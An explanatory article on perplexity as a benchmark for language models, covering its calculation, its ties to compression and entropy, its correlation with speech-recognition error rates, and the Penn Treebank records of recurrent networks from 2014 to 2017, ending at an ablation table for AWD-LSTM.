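# Perplexity as a benchmark for language models: what it measures, how architectures are compared by it, and its limits

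## What perplexity is and how it is calculated

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next into a single number, and a lower number means better prediction. A speech recognition group at IBM introduced the term in the 1970s, and researchers have since used it on nearly every kind of language model, from tables of word counts to the large neural networks behind today's chatbots. It takes little computation and can be calculated on any ordinary text, so nobody has to write questions or grade answers. Researchers have reached different conclusions at different times about whether a model that predicts better also does more useful work.

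### From probabilities to a score

In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the text "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word, 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". Real vocabularies are far larger, often around 100,000 tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. In a neural network, the last step produces a raw score for each token. The softmax function, described in the textbook's chapter *Large Language Models*, then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so that every probability is above zero and they add up to one.

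To test the model, a researcher feeds it a text it has not trained on, one token at a time, and notes the probability it gave to each token that actually followed. After each prediction the model receives the true token, whatever it had rated most likely. How it divided the remaining probability among the wrong tokens makes no difference to the score. Two formulas do the rest:

Average loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

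Perplexity = e^(average loss) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here n is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ is the probability it gave to the second token after seeing the first, and so on. The average loss is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity. In the right-hand form of the second formula, the product of the probabilities is the model's probability for the whole text. That product shrinks with every extra token, so without a correction, long texts would always look harder than short ones. Taking the nth root removes the effect of length, and the minus sign in the exponent inverts the result so that better prediction gives a smaller number.

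*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives the four words the probabilities below, chosen here for easy arithmetic.

| Word | Probability | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.2 | 1.61 | 2.32 |
| really | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| like | 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 |
| chocolate | 0.25 | 1.39 | 2.00 |
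| Average | | 1.50 | 2.16 |

The product of the four probabilities is 0.0025, which gives an average loss of 1.498 nats with natural logarithms or 2.161 bits with base-2 logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The perplexity is the same either way, since e^1.498 and 2^2.161 are both about 4.47.

An n-gram model estimates the next word by counting how often it followed the preceding n−1 words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, trained three of them on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million words from the same newspaper. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word 170, and the one that used the previous two words 109. The corresponding losses are 6.87, 5.14 and 4.69 nats. A given drop in loss always lowers perplexity by the same percentage, about 10 percent for 0.1 nats, which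 helps when comparing a paper that reports perplexity with one that reports loss.

### A count of equally likely choices

A perplexity of 4.47 means the model did as well, on average, as one that had to choose each word from between four and five equally likely candidates. Jurafsky and Martin show why with a toy language of three words, red, blue and green. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of exactly 3 on any text. A second model gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. On the text "red red red red blue" its perplexity is 1.89, although all three colours remain possible at every step.

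The inverse of a model's perplexity is not the same as its success rate. The inverse of 1.89 is 0.53, but someone who always guessed the second model's most likely colour would be right four times out of five. Perplexity can also exceed the size of the vocabulary, which is three words here. On the text "blue blue blue blue red", the second model would have a perplexity of 6.6, more than twice the 3 it would get by spreading its probability evenly.

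### Zeros and confident errors

That 6.6 comes from the logarithm. Each tenfold cut in the probability of the true token adds 2.3 nats to that token's loss, without limit, while raising the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 saves less than a tenth of a nat. If the model in the four-word example had given "like" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.1, the perplexity would have risen from 4.47 to 25. Over a thousand words, the same change would raise perplexity by less than 1 percent, so one bad token hardly matters in a long test, but frequent overconfidence does.

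Perplexity is infinite if a model gives the test text a probability of zero. An n-gram model that works from raw counts gives probability zero to any sequence missing from its training text. Jurafsky and Martin imagine a corpus that contains "ruby" and "slippers" but never "ruby slippers". If the phrase turns up in the test, the product of the probabilities is zero and the perplexity is infinite, however well the model did on everything else. Builders of n-gram models therefore use smoothing, which moves a little probability from sequences in the corpus to sequences missing from it. Crude smoothing can distort the other probabilities. When Jurafsky and Martin added one to every count in a small corpus of restaurant queries, the probability of "to" after "want" fell from 0.66 to 0.26. Neural networks avoid zeros by computing probabilities with the softmax function, which gives every word a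 probability above zero because e raised to any power is positive.

### Prediction as compression

A model's total loss on a text, measured in bits, is also the length, before rounding, of a code for that text. The code comes from arithmetic coding, a lossless compression method from the 1970s. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the method step by step. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into slices, one for each possible next word, each as wide as the word's probability. It keeps the slice for the word that actually occurs and divides it the same way for the next word. With the probabilities above, "I" leaves a slice 0.2 wide, "really" halves it to 0.1, "like" reduces it to 0.01 and "chocolate" to 0.0025. Any number inside the last slice identifies the whole sentence to a receiver who has the same model and can repeat the divisions.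 Specifying a slice that narrow takes about 8.64 bits, four times the average loss of 2.16, and rounding brings the actual code to ten. On long texts the rounding is negligible. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) says that compression depends "almost entirely" on the quality of the model's predictions. A word with probability zero would have a slice of no width, so it could not be encoded.

Delétang and colleagues measured this on the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of English Wikipedia. The compression program gzip reduced the file to 32.3 percent of its size. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), reduced it to 8.3 percent, or about 0.66 bits per byte. However, the receiver also needs the model to decompress the file, and with the model's parameters included, the compressed file is 140 times larger than the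 original. Chinchilla's training data also included Wikipedia, so some of its advantage may come from training on the same text.

### The floor under the score

No model can push perplexity down to 1 on ordinary text, because writers do not always choose the most predictable word. The limit is the entropy of the text, a quantity from information theory: the average number of bits per token that the best possible code would need. Suppose that some process really does draw red 80 percent of the time and the other two colours 10 percent each. The model that assigns exactly those probabilities is then perfect, and its perplexity is still 1.89 in the long run. Any other set of probabilities does worse. A model's loss is thus the entropy of the text plus a penalty for the mismatch between its probabilities and the true ones, and only the penalty can shrink. (A model can beat the floor on a short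 text by luck, or on a long one by having memorised it.)

Nobody knows the true probabilities of real language, so researchers have to estimate the floor. The first attempt was Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), which used people as the predictors. Shannon showed a subject part of a passage and asked for the next letter, counting the space as a 27th letter. The subject guessed until correct, and Shannon recorded the number of tries. In one run of 102 characters, the subject got 79 right on the first try. The list of tries contains the same information as the passage, because an identical guesser could use it to reconstruct every letter. The entropy of the list, calculated from how often each number of tries occurs, therefore gives an upper bound on the entropy of the text. A second formula using the same frequencies gives a lower bound.

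Shannon's bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter for subjects who could see the preceding 100 letters, and the paper's summary gives "something of the order of one bit per letter". The data were a hundred samples from one biography of Thomas Jefferson, and Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error. The proof of the lower bound also assumes an ideal guesser, which people are not. At an average of 4.5 letters per word plus a space, the bounds correspond to a wide range of perplexity per word, from about 10 to about 140.

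Language models can now do the same prediction task on far longer passages. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, tested four models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters on web pages, Wikipedia and poetry. With 100 characters of context, the models' loss on web text was within Shannon's bounds. It continued to fall slowly up to about 10,000 characters of context, with no sign of levelling off. A model's loss can only overestimate the entropy, so the entropy of such text must be lower still. Loss was much higher on poems than on web pages and seemed to reach a plateau, but the experiment cannot show whether this is because poetry is harder to predict or because the models were trained on less of it. Either way, a perplexity means little unless the test text is specified.

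### The kinds of model

Neural language models differ mainly in how they carry information forward from earlier words. The Stanford lecture slides *RNNs and LSTMs* define a recurrent network as one with a cycle in its connections, so that its state at each word depends on its own earlier output. It processes text step by step and has a memory of fixed size. The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, is a recurrent network with gates that control what the memory keeps, adds and passes on. According to teaching material from Aalto University, the gates make links between distant words easier to learn but do not guarantee perfect retention. The Transformer, which dates from 2017 and was first designed for machine translation, instead uses a mechanism called attention to look back directly at all the earlier tokens in its window.

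Perplexity is best suited to base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Pretraining adjusts a network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it reduces the same average loss that defines perplexity. The resulting model continues text well but follows instructions badly. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and replied that the small dog crossed the road, which is a fairly probable continuation. Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining: practice on instructions with good responses, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

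### Training, validation and test text

Perplexity is a useful measure only when it is calculated on text the model has not seen. Jurafsky and Martin trained an n-gram model on Shakespeare's complete works, about 885,000 words, and had it generate sentences using three words of context. One sentence it produced, "It cannot be but so", appears word for word in *King John*. Only six different words follow "It cannot be" in the corpus, so a model like this scores very well on Shakespeare and poorly on a newspaper.

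Researchers therefore divide their text into three parts. The model learns from the training text. Researchers use the validation text, which Jurafsky and Martin call the development set, to compare versions of the model and choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as layer size. They save the test text for the end. Repeated scoring on it can gradually fit the model to that text, even if the model never trains on it, if researchers keep the changes that improve the score. Jurafsky and Martin advise running the test once, or very few times. Standard corpora come already divided so that different groups report scores on the same words. For scores to be comparable, the models' vocabularies must also match, since splitting a text into different tokens changes the n in the formula.

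Jurafsky and Martin call perplexity an intrinsic measure, meaning that it can be calculated without building the model into an application. The alternative is to put each of two models into a complete system, such as a speech recogniser, and compare the accuracy of the transcripts. They regard this as the only way to know that an improvement helps with the task, and they recommend it wherever it is practical, because a better perplexity does not guarantee a better transcript.

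## Speech recognition, the task perplexity was invented for

Speech recognisers of the 1970s worked only on narrow tasks, and an error rate meant little unless one knew how hard the task was. Many tasks came with a finite-state grammar, a network that lists the words allowed next at each point in a sentence. Vocabulary size seemed a natural measure of difficulty. Jelinek, Mercer and colleagues (1977), the IBM group behind the term perplexity, used counterexamples to show that it was inadequate in *Perplexity—a measure of the difficulty of speech recognition tasks*. They rejected branching factors too, which are averages of how many words the grammar allows next. Their table covered three tasks of the time:

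| Task | Vocabulary | Dynamic branching factor | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM-Lasers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 21.11 |
| IBM-Raleigh | 250 | 7.32 | 7.74 |
| CMU-AIX05 | 1,011 | 35 | 6.41 |

The CMU task has four times the vocabulary of the Raleigh task and nearly five times its branching factor, but its perplexity is lower. To see how this can happen, suppose every command consists of the word "call" and one of a hundred names. The grammar allows one word at the first step and a hundred at the second, so the average branching factor is 50.5. If the names are equally likely, the perplexity is 10, the square root of 1 × 100. Perplexity is the better guide to the task's difficulty, because two successive choices among ten words each also produce a hundred possible sentences.

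A grammar on its own contains no probabilities, so Jelinek and colleagues assigned the ones that gave the highest entropy, which they showed can be found for any finite-state grammar. They also acknowledged that perplexity had weaknesses. One is that it ignores how the words sound. According to ISIP's *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a page of teaching material, recognisers made almost no errors on spoken digits, with a perplexity of 11, and 8 percent on strings of letters and digits, with a perplexity of 36. But the error rate was 4 percent on a 1,000-word task with a perplexity of 60. Conversational speech had a lower perplexity than the *Wall Street Journal* (100 to 150, against 200 to 250) but twice the error rate (30 percent, against 15).

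These comparisons use perplexity to measure the difficulty of a task. Most later work keeps the task fixed and uses perplexity to compare language models.

### How a recogniser uses a language model

Jelinek framed speech recognition as a search for the word sequence W that maximizes P(A|W) × P(W), where A is the acoustic data. The acoustic model supplies P(A|W), the probability of the acoustic data if the speaker said those words. The language model supplies P(W), the probability that a speaker would say those words.

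Lecture slides from Columbia University illustrate the roles of the acoustic model and the language model with two similar-sounding sentences, "It is easy to recognize speech" and "It is easy to wreck a nice peach". Suppose the acoustic model rates the second as twice as probable, but the language model rates the first as a thousand times more probable. Multiplying the probabilities then favours the first by a factor of 500. True homophones, such as "our" and "hour", sound the same, so the choice between them depends almost entirely on the language model. A language model that predicts ordinary sentences better should therefore lead to the right choice more often.

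In practice, recognisers raise the language model's probability to a power, typically 12 to 16, before multiplying it by the acoustic model's. Vincent Vanhoucke explained this in a comment on Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* (2013), and Ciprian Chelba added in another comment that recognisers also subtract a penalty for each word in the candidate transcript. The power brings the two models' scores into a similar range, and engineers choose it by trial. The effect of a new language model on the transcript therefore depends partly on how carefully they have tuned the power.

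For decades the language model in this product was usually an n-gram model. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from the previous two. If "to recognize" occurs 200 times in the training text and "to recognize speech" 10 times, the raw estimate for "speech" after "to recognize" is 0.05. Longer contexts are rarer, so their counts are less reliable. To compensate, Jelinek and Mercer's 1980 smoothing method mixes the trigram estimate with estimates from one word of context and from none. Chen and Goodman (1999) compared smoothing methods of this kind, which change how the model estimates probabilities but not its structure. Better smoothing lowered the loss on test text and improved recognition.

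### From perplexity to word error rate

Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words in a transcript, divided by the number of words the speaker actually said. To see how much of it depends on the language model, Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen kept the acoustic models, the training speech and the test sentences the same and changed only the language model. The test sentences came from the *Wall Street Journal* and used only its 5,000 commonest words. Language Log published the results:

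| Language model | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Previous two words | 58 | 5.1% |
| Previous word | 110 | 7.4% |
| Word frequencies only | 742 | 32.8% |
| None (all words equally likely) | 4,987 | 69.2% |

Klakow and Peters had studied the relation systematically in *Testing the correlation of word error rate and perplexity* (2002). They proposed a power law:

Word error rate = b × perplexity^a

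This is a straight line with slope a on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. Between the top two rows of Lee and Chen's table, a is about 0.58, so halving perplexity would remove about a third of the errors. The law cannot hold everywhere, because the error rate levels off as a recogniser gets most words wrong. Language Log found that the four results lie close to a line if the logarithm of the ratio of wrong words to right ones replaces the error rate. The two curves are almost the same at low error rates.

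The constants a and b depend on the recogniser and the recordings as much as on the language model. Robertson, Penn and Dunbar (2024), in *Quantifying the Role of Textual Predictability in Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that Klakow and Peters saw a fall and b rise as acoustic conditions became harder. The 2024 paper's own data fit that pattern, although it varied the text and kept the language model fixed. It sorted utterances into three bands by how well a recurrent network predicted the words. On clean audiobook recordings, one recogniser with a trigram model got 3.7 percent of words wrong in the most predictable band and 7.8 percent in the least predictable. On interviews with African American speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, the rates were 56.2 and 69.0 percent. From the least to the most predictable band, the error rate fell by about half on the audiobooks but by less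 than a fifth on the interviews, where the acoustic model caused most of the errors.

Joshua Goodman's *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (2001) proposed that the error rate itself, not its logarithm, is linear in log-perplexity. A large percentage cut in perplexity is a much smaller percentage cut in its logarithm, so researchers would need very large reductions in perplexity to get useful reductions in errors. Goodman offered this "with little evidence", and his experiments covered too narrow a range to distinguish the two relationships. *Classification Error Bound for Low Bayes Error Conditions in Machine Learning* (2025) gives some theoretical support for this kind of link. Assuming a perfect acoustic model, it derives an approximate upper limit on the error rate that falls linearly as log-perplexity falls. Two models with the same perplexity can still have different error rates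 below that limit.

### When a lower perplexity did not help

The models in Lee and Chen's table are all simple n-gram models, and their perplexities differ by a factor of up to 86. Researchers in the 1990s usually compared models with much closer perplexities, and often models of different kinds. In *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition*, Ueberla (1994) wrote that perplexity had correlated well with accuracy many times, but already knew of cases where the model with the higher perplexity gave the better transcript.

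Two later studies looked for a replacement for perplexity. Iyer, Ostendorf and Meteer (1997), in *Analyzing and Predicting Language Model Improvements*, trained a decision tree to predict changes in the error rate from features such as word length and the probabilities that n-gram models of different lengths gave each word. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998), in *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models*, tried two methods, both of which predicted the error rate better than perplexity did. One used a curve learned from data that relates a word's probability to its chance of being misrecognised, and the other simulated the recogniser's mistakes. Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf (1999), in *A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation*, report that by then perplexity was known to track errors well among simple n-gram models on tasks like the *Wall Street Journal*, but poorly once the models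 became more complicated.

Clarkson and Robinson (1999), in *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, showed that two models with the same perplexity can lead to different word error rates. The first was a trigram model with a perplexity of 134.4 on broadcast news. The second was a mixture of smaller models, each trained on text of one topic or style, and it was given only 42 percent of the training data so that its perplexity would match. The trigram model led to a word error rate of 37.9 percent and the mixture to 39.3 percent. The two models gave the test words high, middling and low probabilities almost equally often, so the difference had to come from the probabilities of words that did not occur. Perplexity leaves these out, but a recogniser uses them when it compares the right word with rivals that sound similar.

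Perplexity does not account for which words sound alike. If a model raises the probability of "Jefferson" after "Thomas" from 0.5 to 0.9, perplexity falls, but the transcript stays the same when the recording is clear and no likely alternative sounds like "Jefferson". If the correct word is "speech" and the model moves some probability from "banana" to "peach", leaving "speech" unchanged, perplexity stays the same but the recogniser becomes more likely to make a mistake. Chelba (2026), in *Acoustic Sensitive Language Model Perplexity for Automatic Speech Recognition*, proposes measuring how well the system predicts the correct words given the recorded sound, so that only confusions the acoustic model permits would count.

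Clarkson and Robinson also compared perplexity with the error rate across 50 language models: n-gram models, mixtures, and cache models, which raise the probability of recently used words. The correlation was 0.955, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Perplexity did better here than on the matched pair because these models differed in type, training corpus and amount of data, so many of the gaps between them were large, and perplexity ranks models well when the gaps are large. With log-perplexity the correlation was 0.966, which slightly supports Goodman's view. Adding information about how each model spread its probability over all the words raised it to 0.971. When Clarkson and Robinson used this combined measure to choose the weights in their mixtures, the error rate fell by only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

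Ito and colleagues found much weaker correlations when they mixed text from the task with text from elsewhere. In their first experiment, they combined a small set of Japanese dialogues about sightseeing in Kyoto with about 97,000 words of other dialogue in 47 ways, and simulated a recogniser that misrecognised 13 percent of the sounds. The correlation between perplexity and word accuracy was −0.36. In their second, 11 mixtures of telephone conversations and CNN news gave a correlation with a magnitude of 0.59. However, the accuracies of these 11 models were all within about 1.5 percentage points of one another, so small accidents in the search could hide a real relationship.

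### Recognisers with a language model inside

The IBM formula assumes that the acoustic model contains no information about which sentences are likely. Today's end-to-end recognisers, single neural networks trained to turn sound into text, learn some of this information from their training transcripts. *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (Zeineldeen, Zeyer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the power law still holds for such systems. Adding a separate Transformer language model still cut the error rate on English audiobooks from 5.00 to 3.88 percent. When the recogniser could use only 0.3 seconds of sound around each point, the language model cut the rate from 40.83 to 18.05 percent, so it helped more when the recogniser had less context of its own.

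The relation between perplexity and errors was no longer one straight line. On one set of English audiobook recordings, a was 0.267 for language models with a perplexity below 50 and 0.092 above it, so halving perplexity would remove about 17 percent of the errors in the lower range and 6 percent in the higher one. On conversational and other spontaneous Spanish, the values were only 0.046 and 0.014. Zeineldeen and colleagues think the likely reason is the amount of new text, since the English language models were trained on about 80 times as many words as the recogniser's transcripts contained, and the Spanish ones on about six times as many.

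The overlap was clearer in a second type of recogniser, whose decoder predicts each token from the earlier tokens as well as from the sound. The decoder therefore contains a language model of its own, whose perplexity Zeineldeen and colleagues estimated at 110. Improving a separate language model gave almost no further gain while its perplexity was above about 100. Below that level, a was 0.20, and it rose to 0.29 when the researchers subtracted the decoder's own language model from the score.

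Zeineldeen and colleagues also changed one language model's perplexity fourfold with almost no effect on the transcripts. They sharpened or flattened its probabilities by dividing its raw scores by a constant before the softmax. Perplexity ranged from 34 to 135, while the error rate stayed between 3.71 and 3.87 percent. Dividing the scores is equivalent to raising the probabilities to a power and rescaling them. A recogniser already raises the language model's probabilities to a power, and they retuned that power each time, which undid most of the change. A model can therefore have a poor perplexity because it is over- or underconfident, even if it ranks the candidate sentences well.

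### Why perplexity remained in use

Perplexity remained in use despite these findings, mainly because the error rate takes far more work to measure. Measuring it requires a complete recogniser, transcribed recordings and a fresh search through candidate transcripts for every language model, whereas perplexity takes one pass over a text. Someone choosing the weights for a mixture may want to try hundreds of settings, and Ito and colleagues estimated that doing this by error rate would take thousands of recognition experiments. Ueberla added that scoring the language model separately keeps the result from depending on the peculiarities of one recogniser's other parts.

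The proposed replacements gave up some of these advantages. Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld concluded that, since no measure correlated perfectly with the word error rate, only the error rate itself was useful. Ito and colleagues disagreed. They compared the probability of each correct word with that of the most probable competing word, ignoring differences beyond an upper and a lower limit. The correlation with accuracy rose to 0.82 and 0.81 in their two experiments. But they had chosen the limits to give the highest correlation on the same data, the best limits differed greatly between the experiments, and they knew of no way to set them in advance. The measure was also hard to calculate for models other than n-grams.

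## The Penn Treebank record table for recurrent networks, 2014 to 2017

In the mid-2010s, researchers who built recurrent networks usually compared them by perplexity alone, without testing them in a speech recogniser. They mostly used the Penn Treebank, a small corpus of newspaper text. Between 2014 and 2017, the best perplexity for a single model fell from 78.4 to 57.3. The record holders differed in size, structure and training method, so the scores alone do not show which change helped. The model that scored 57.3 was an ordinary LSTM, a design from 1997, with better training.

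### Four corpora

The Penn Treebank (PTB) is a collection of English text that Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz annotated with grammatical structure and described in 1993. Language modellers ignore the annotations and use *Wall Street Journal* articles from the collection, in a version that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues prepared in 2010. Mikolov's group put every word in lower case, removed the punctuation, replaced each number with "N" and replaced all but the 10,000 most common words with a single marker. "In 1989, IBM sold 4,500 typewriters" would become "in N ibm sold N" followed by the marker, if "typewriters" is not among the 10,000. Models only have to predict the marker instead of the original word, which makes the task easier.

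In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) considered this text too unlike real language, mainly because it has no rare words. They built two replacements, WikiText-2 and WikiText-103, from Wikipedia articles that editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". Both keep capitals, punctuation and numbers, and use the marker only for words that occur fewer than three times in the training text. The two datasets share validation and test articles, but their scores are not comparable, because a model tested on WikiText-103 must predict many words that WikiText-2 replaces with the marker.

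The fourth corpus, enwik8, is the first tenth of the Wikipedia file that Delétang and colleagues compressed. Models predict it one character at a time, including foreign alphabets and page markup, and researchers report the average loss in bits per character.

| Corpus | Training text | Test text | Vocabulary | Unknown words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 929,590 words | 82,431 words | 10,000 words | 4.8% |
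| WikiText-2 | 2.1 million words | 245,569 words | 33,278 words | 2.6% |
| WikiText-103 | 103 million words | 245,569 words | 267,735 words | 0.4% |
| enwik8 | 90 million characters | 5 million characters | 205 characters | – |

PTB also has a validation text of about 73,000 words.

### The records

Authors in this period usually reprinted the PTB scores of earlier papers and added their own at the bottom. In 2012, an n-gram model that used the previous four words had scored 141.2 and a plain recurrent network 124.7. The main results after that, all for single models, were:

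| Model | Year | Parameters | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with dropout, 650 units per layer | 2014 | 20 million | 82.7 |
| LSTM with dropout, 1,500 units per layer | 2014 | 66 million | 78.4 |
| Same size, variational dropout | 2015 | 66 million | 75.2 |
| Same, with shared embeddings | 2016 | 51 million | 73.2 |
| Same, in another group's version | 2016 | 51 million | 69.0 |
| Recurrent highway network | 2016 | 23 million | 65.4 |
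| Cell found by neural architecture search | 2016 | 54 million | 62.4 |
| AWD-LSTM | 2017 | 24 million | 57.3 |

Every model in the table was trained and tested on the same text with the same vocabulary, so the scores can be compared directly. The benchmark does not fix anything else, so the number of parameters varies by a factor of three, and each group chose its own dropout rates, learning rates and length of training.

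### The LSTM's gates

A plain recurrent network recalculates its whole state at every word. In training, the error signal that adjusts the weights passes back through these steps, and each step multiplies it by some factor. With a factor of 0.9, 2.5 percent of the signal is left after 35 steps, the number over which many of these networks were trained. With a factor above 1, the signal can grow out of control. Either way, the network has trouble learning that a word depends on something much earlier.

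An LSTM adds a separate memory, which it changes by addition. At each step, every memory unit has three gates, called forget (f), input (i) and output (o). Each gate is a number between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from its current input and its own previous output. The network also calculates a candidate value g between −1 and 1. Then:

New memory = f × old memory + i × g

Output = o × tanh(new memory)

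The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose a unit's old memory is 0.8, its forget gate 0.9, its input gate 0.1, its candidate −0.5 and its output gate 0.5. The new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.67, and the output is 0.5 × tanh(0.67), or about 0.29. If the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate near 0, the memory stays almost unchanged over many words, and so does the error signal passed back through them.

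In the networks in the table, an input embedding turns each word into a list of numbers, two or three LSTM layers process the lists, and an output embedding turns the result into a score for each word in the vocabulary. In the network with 66 million parameters, each embedding has 10,000 × 1,500 = 15 million parameters and each of the two LSTM layers has about 18 million.

### Dropout

That is 71 parameters for every word of training text, enough for the network to memorize much of it. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, found that without regularization, larger LSTMs did worse on new text than one with 200 units per layer, which had a perplexity of 114.5.

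The remedy was dropout, which sets a random selection of a network's values to zero at each training step so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. Dropout was thought to work poorly in recurrent networks. If it set a random half of the memory to zero at every step, a given value would have about a one in 34 billion chance of surviving 35 steps. Zaremba and colleagues therefore applied it only to the connections from one layer to the next, not to those from one word to the next. In a two-layer network, information from an earlier word then passes through dropout three times before reaching a prediction, regardless of how many words lie between. A 650-unit network with half the values dropped reached a perplexity of 82.7, and a 1,500-unit network with 65 percent dropped reached 78.4. Averaging the predictions of 38 such networks gave 68.7.

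This left the word-to-word connections without any protection against memorisation. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *A Theoretically Grounded Application of Dropout in Recurrent Neural Networks*, treated the network's weights as random variables. Their derivation draws the weights once per sequence, which in practice means dropping the same units at every word. Noise then does not build up from step to step, so dropout can also apply to the word-to-word connections. They also applied dropout to the vocabulary, so that if "the" is dropped, every "the" in the sequence is dropped. This method, variational dropout, brought the 1,500-unit LSTM to 75.2. Gal and Ghahramani got 73.4 by also using dropout at test time and averaging the predictions, which took 1,000 runs over the test text according to Merity and colleagues (2016).

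### Sharing the input and output embeddings

The input and output embeddings each contain one list of numbers per word, and in these networks the lists are the same length. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, used a single matrix for both, which removed 15 million parameters. They also noted that each training step updates the input embedding only for the word just read, so rare words get few updates, but updates the output embedding for every word in the vocabulary. A shared embedding gets both kinds of update.

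Sharing the input and output embeddings lowered the test perplexity of Zaremba and colleagues' 1,500-unit LSTM from 78.4 to 74.3. Its training perplexity rose from 37.8 to 48.5, so the gain came from less memorisation. Press and Wolf reached 73.2 by adding variational dropout.

Inan, Khosravi and Socher (2016), in *Tying Word Vectors and Word Classifiers*, derived the same method from theory. The ordinary loss ignores how a model divides probability among the wrong words, so when the next word is "couch", "sofa" earns no more credit than "Tuesday". They added a second term to the loss that rewards probability on words whose embeddings resemble the correct word's. They showed that, under idealised conditions, this term pushes the output embedding into the same space as the input embedding, so one matrix can serve as both from the start. Sharing the matrix lowered their large LSTM's perplexity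 from 72.6 to 69.0, and adding the extra loss term lowered it to 68.5.

Inan and colleagues' baseline scored 72.6 without weight sharing, already better than the 73.2 Press and Wolf reached with it. It was also 2.6 points better than Gal and Ghahramani's result for a network of the same size with the same type of dropout. Inan and colleagues mention only small changes to the earlier recipe, such as not applying dropout to the input embedding. Differences of two or three points between papers could therefore come from training details that few readers would notice.

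Sharing the input and output embeddings is still common in small and medium-sized models, where it saves the largest proportion of parameters. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), the two embeddings make up 73 percent of a language model with 70 million parameters and about 9 percent of one with 2.8 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 among the models that share them, and DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 among those that do not.

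### New designs for the recurrent step

In *Recurrent Highway Networks*, Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) replaced the LSTM with a network that updates its state several times in a row for each word, with gates at every update. They reported that increasing the updates per word from one to ten, with the number of parameters fixed, lowered perplexity from 90.6 to 65.4. On enwik8, their largest network reached 1.27 bits per character.

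Zilly and colleagues note that a recurrent highway network with one update per word is close to an LSTM, but well-trained LSTMs had already scored far below that network's perplexity of 90.6. Zilly's team used the same training settings for every depth and then tuned the ten-update network further. The settings probably suited the deep networks better than the shallow ones, in which case the comparison exaggerates the benefit of depth.

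Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, used a small LSTM, the controller, to design new recurrent cells by choosing operations such as addition, multiplication and tanh. Their program built a network from each design, trained it on PTB and measured its validation perplexity, and the controller received a higher reward for a lower perplexity. The search tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10^16 possible cells. For the best cell, Zoph and Le then tuned the learning rate, initial weights, dropout rates and the point at which the learning rate began to fall. The resulting models reached perplexities of 64.0 with 25 million parameters and 62.4 with 54 million.

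That second search makes the record hard to interpret, because the LSTM scores in Zoph and Le's table came from earlier papers with different settings. Zoph and Le did train their own LSTM for a character-level test. With 6.57 million parameters each, the new cell scored 1.228 bits per character and the LSTM 1.243, a difference of about 1 percent.

### AWD-LSTM

Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) returned to the standard LSTM equations in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*. They used three layers of 1,150 units, shared embeddings with only 400 numbers per word, and variational dropout between the layers. The name AWD-LSTM refers to their two main additions, averaged SGD and weight-dropping.

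Weight-dropping sets half of the weights on the word-to-word connections to zero and keeps the same ones at zero for the whole sequence, rather than erasing some of the values that pass along these connections. Because this happens once, before the network processes the sequence, builders can still use the fast LSTM code that chip makers supply.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small batch of text, works out which change in the weights would lower the loss on it, and moves the weights a little that way. The direction differs slightly from batch to batch, so late in training the weights jitter around a good solution. Averaged SGD cancels much of this jitter by averaging the weights over many steps. It is hard to know when to start averaging, so Merity and colleagues checked the validation perplexity after each pass through the training text and started once it had stopped improving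 for several checks.

They also added two activation penalties to the loss. One grows with the size of the last layer's outputs, and the other with the change in those outputs from one word to the next. A smaller adjustment was to vary the length of the training sequences so that the breaks between them fell at different words from pass to pass.

To see what each part contributed, Merity and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured the test perplexity again:

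| Version | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Full AWD-LSTM | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Without weight-dropping | 68.9 | 74.9 |
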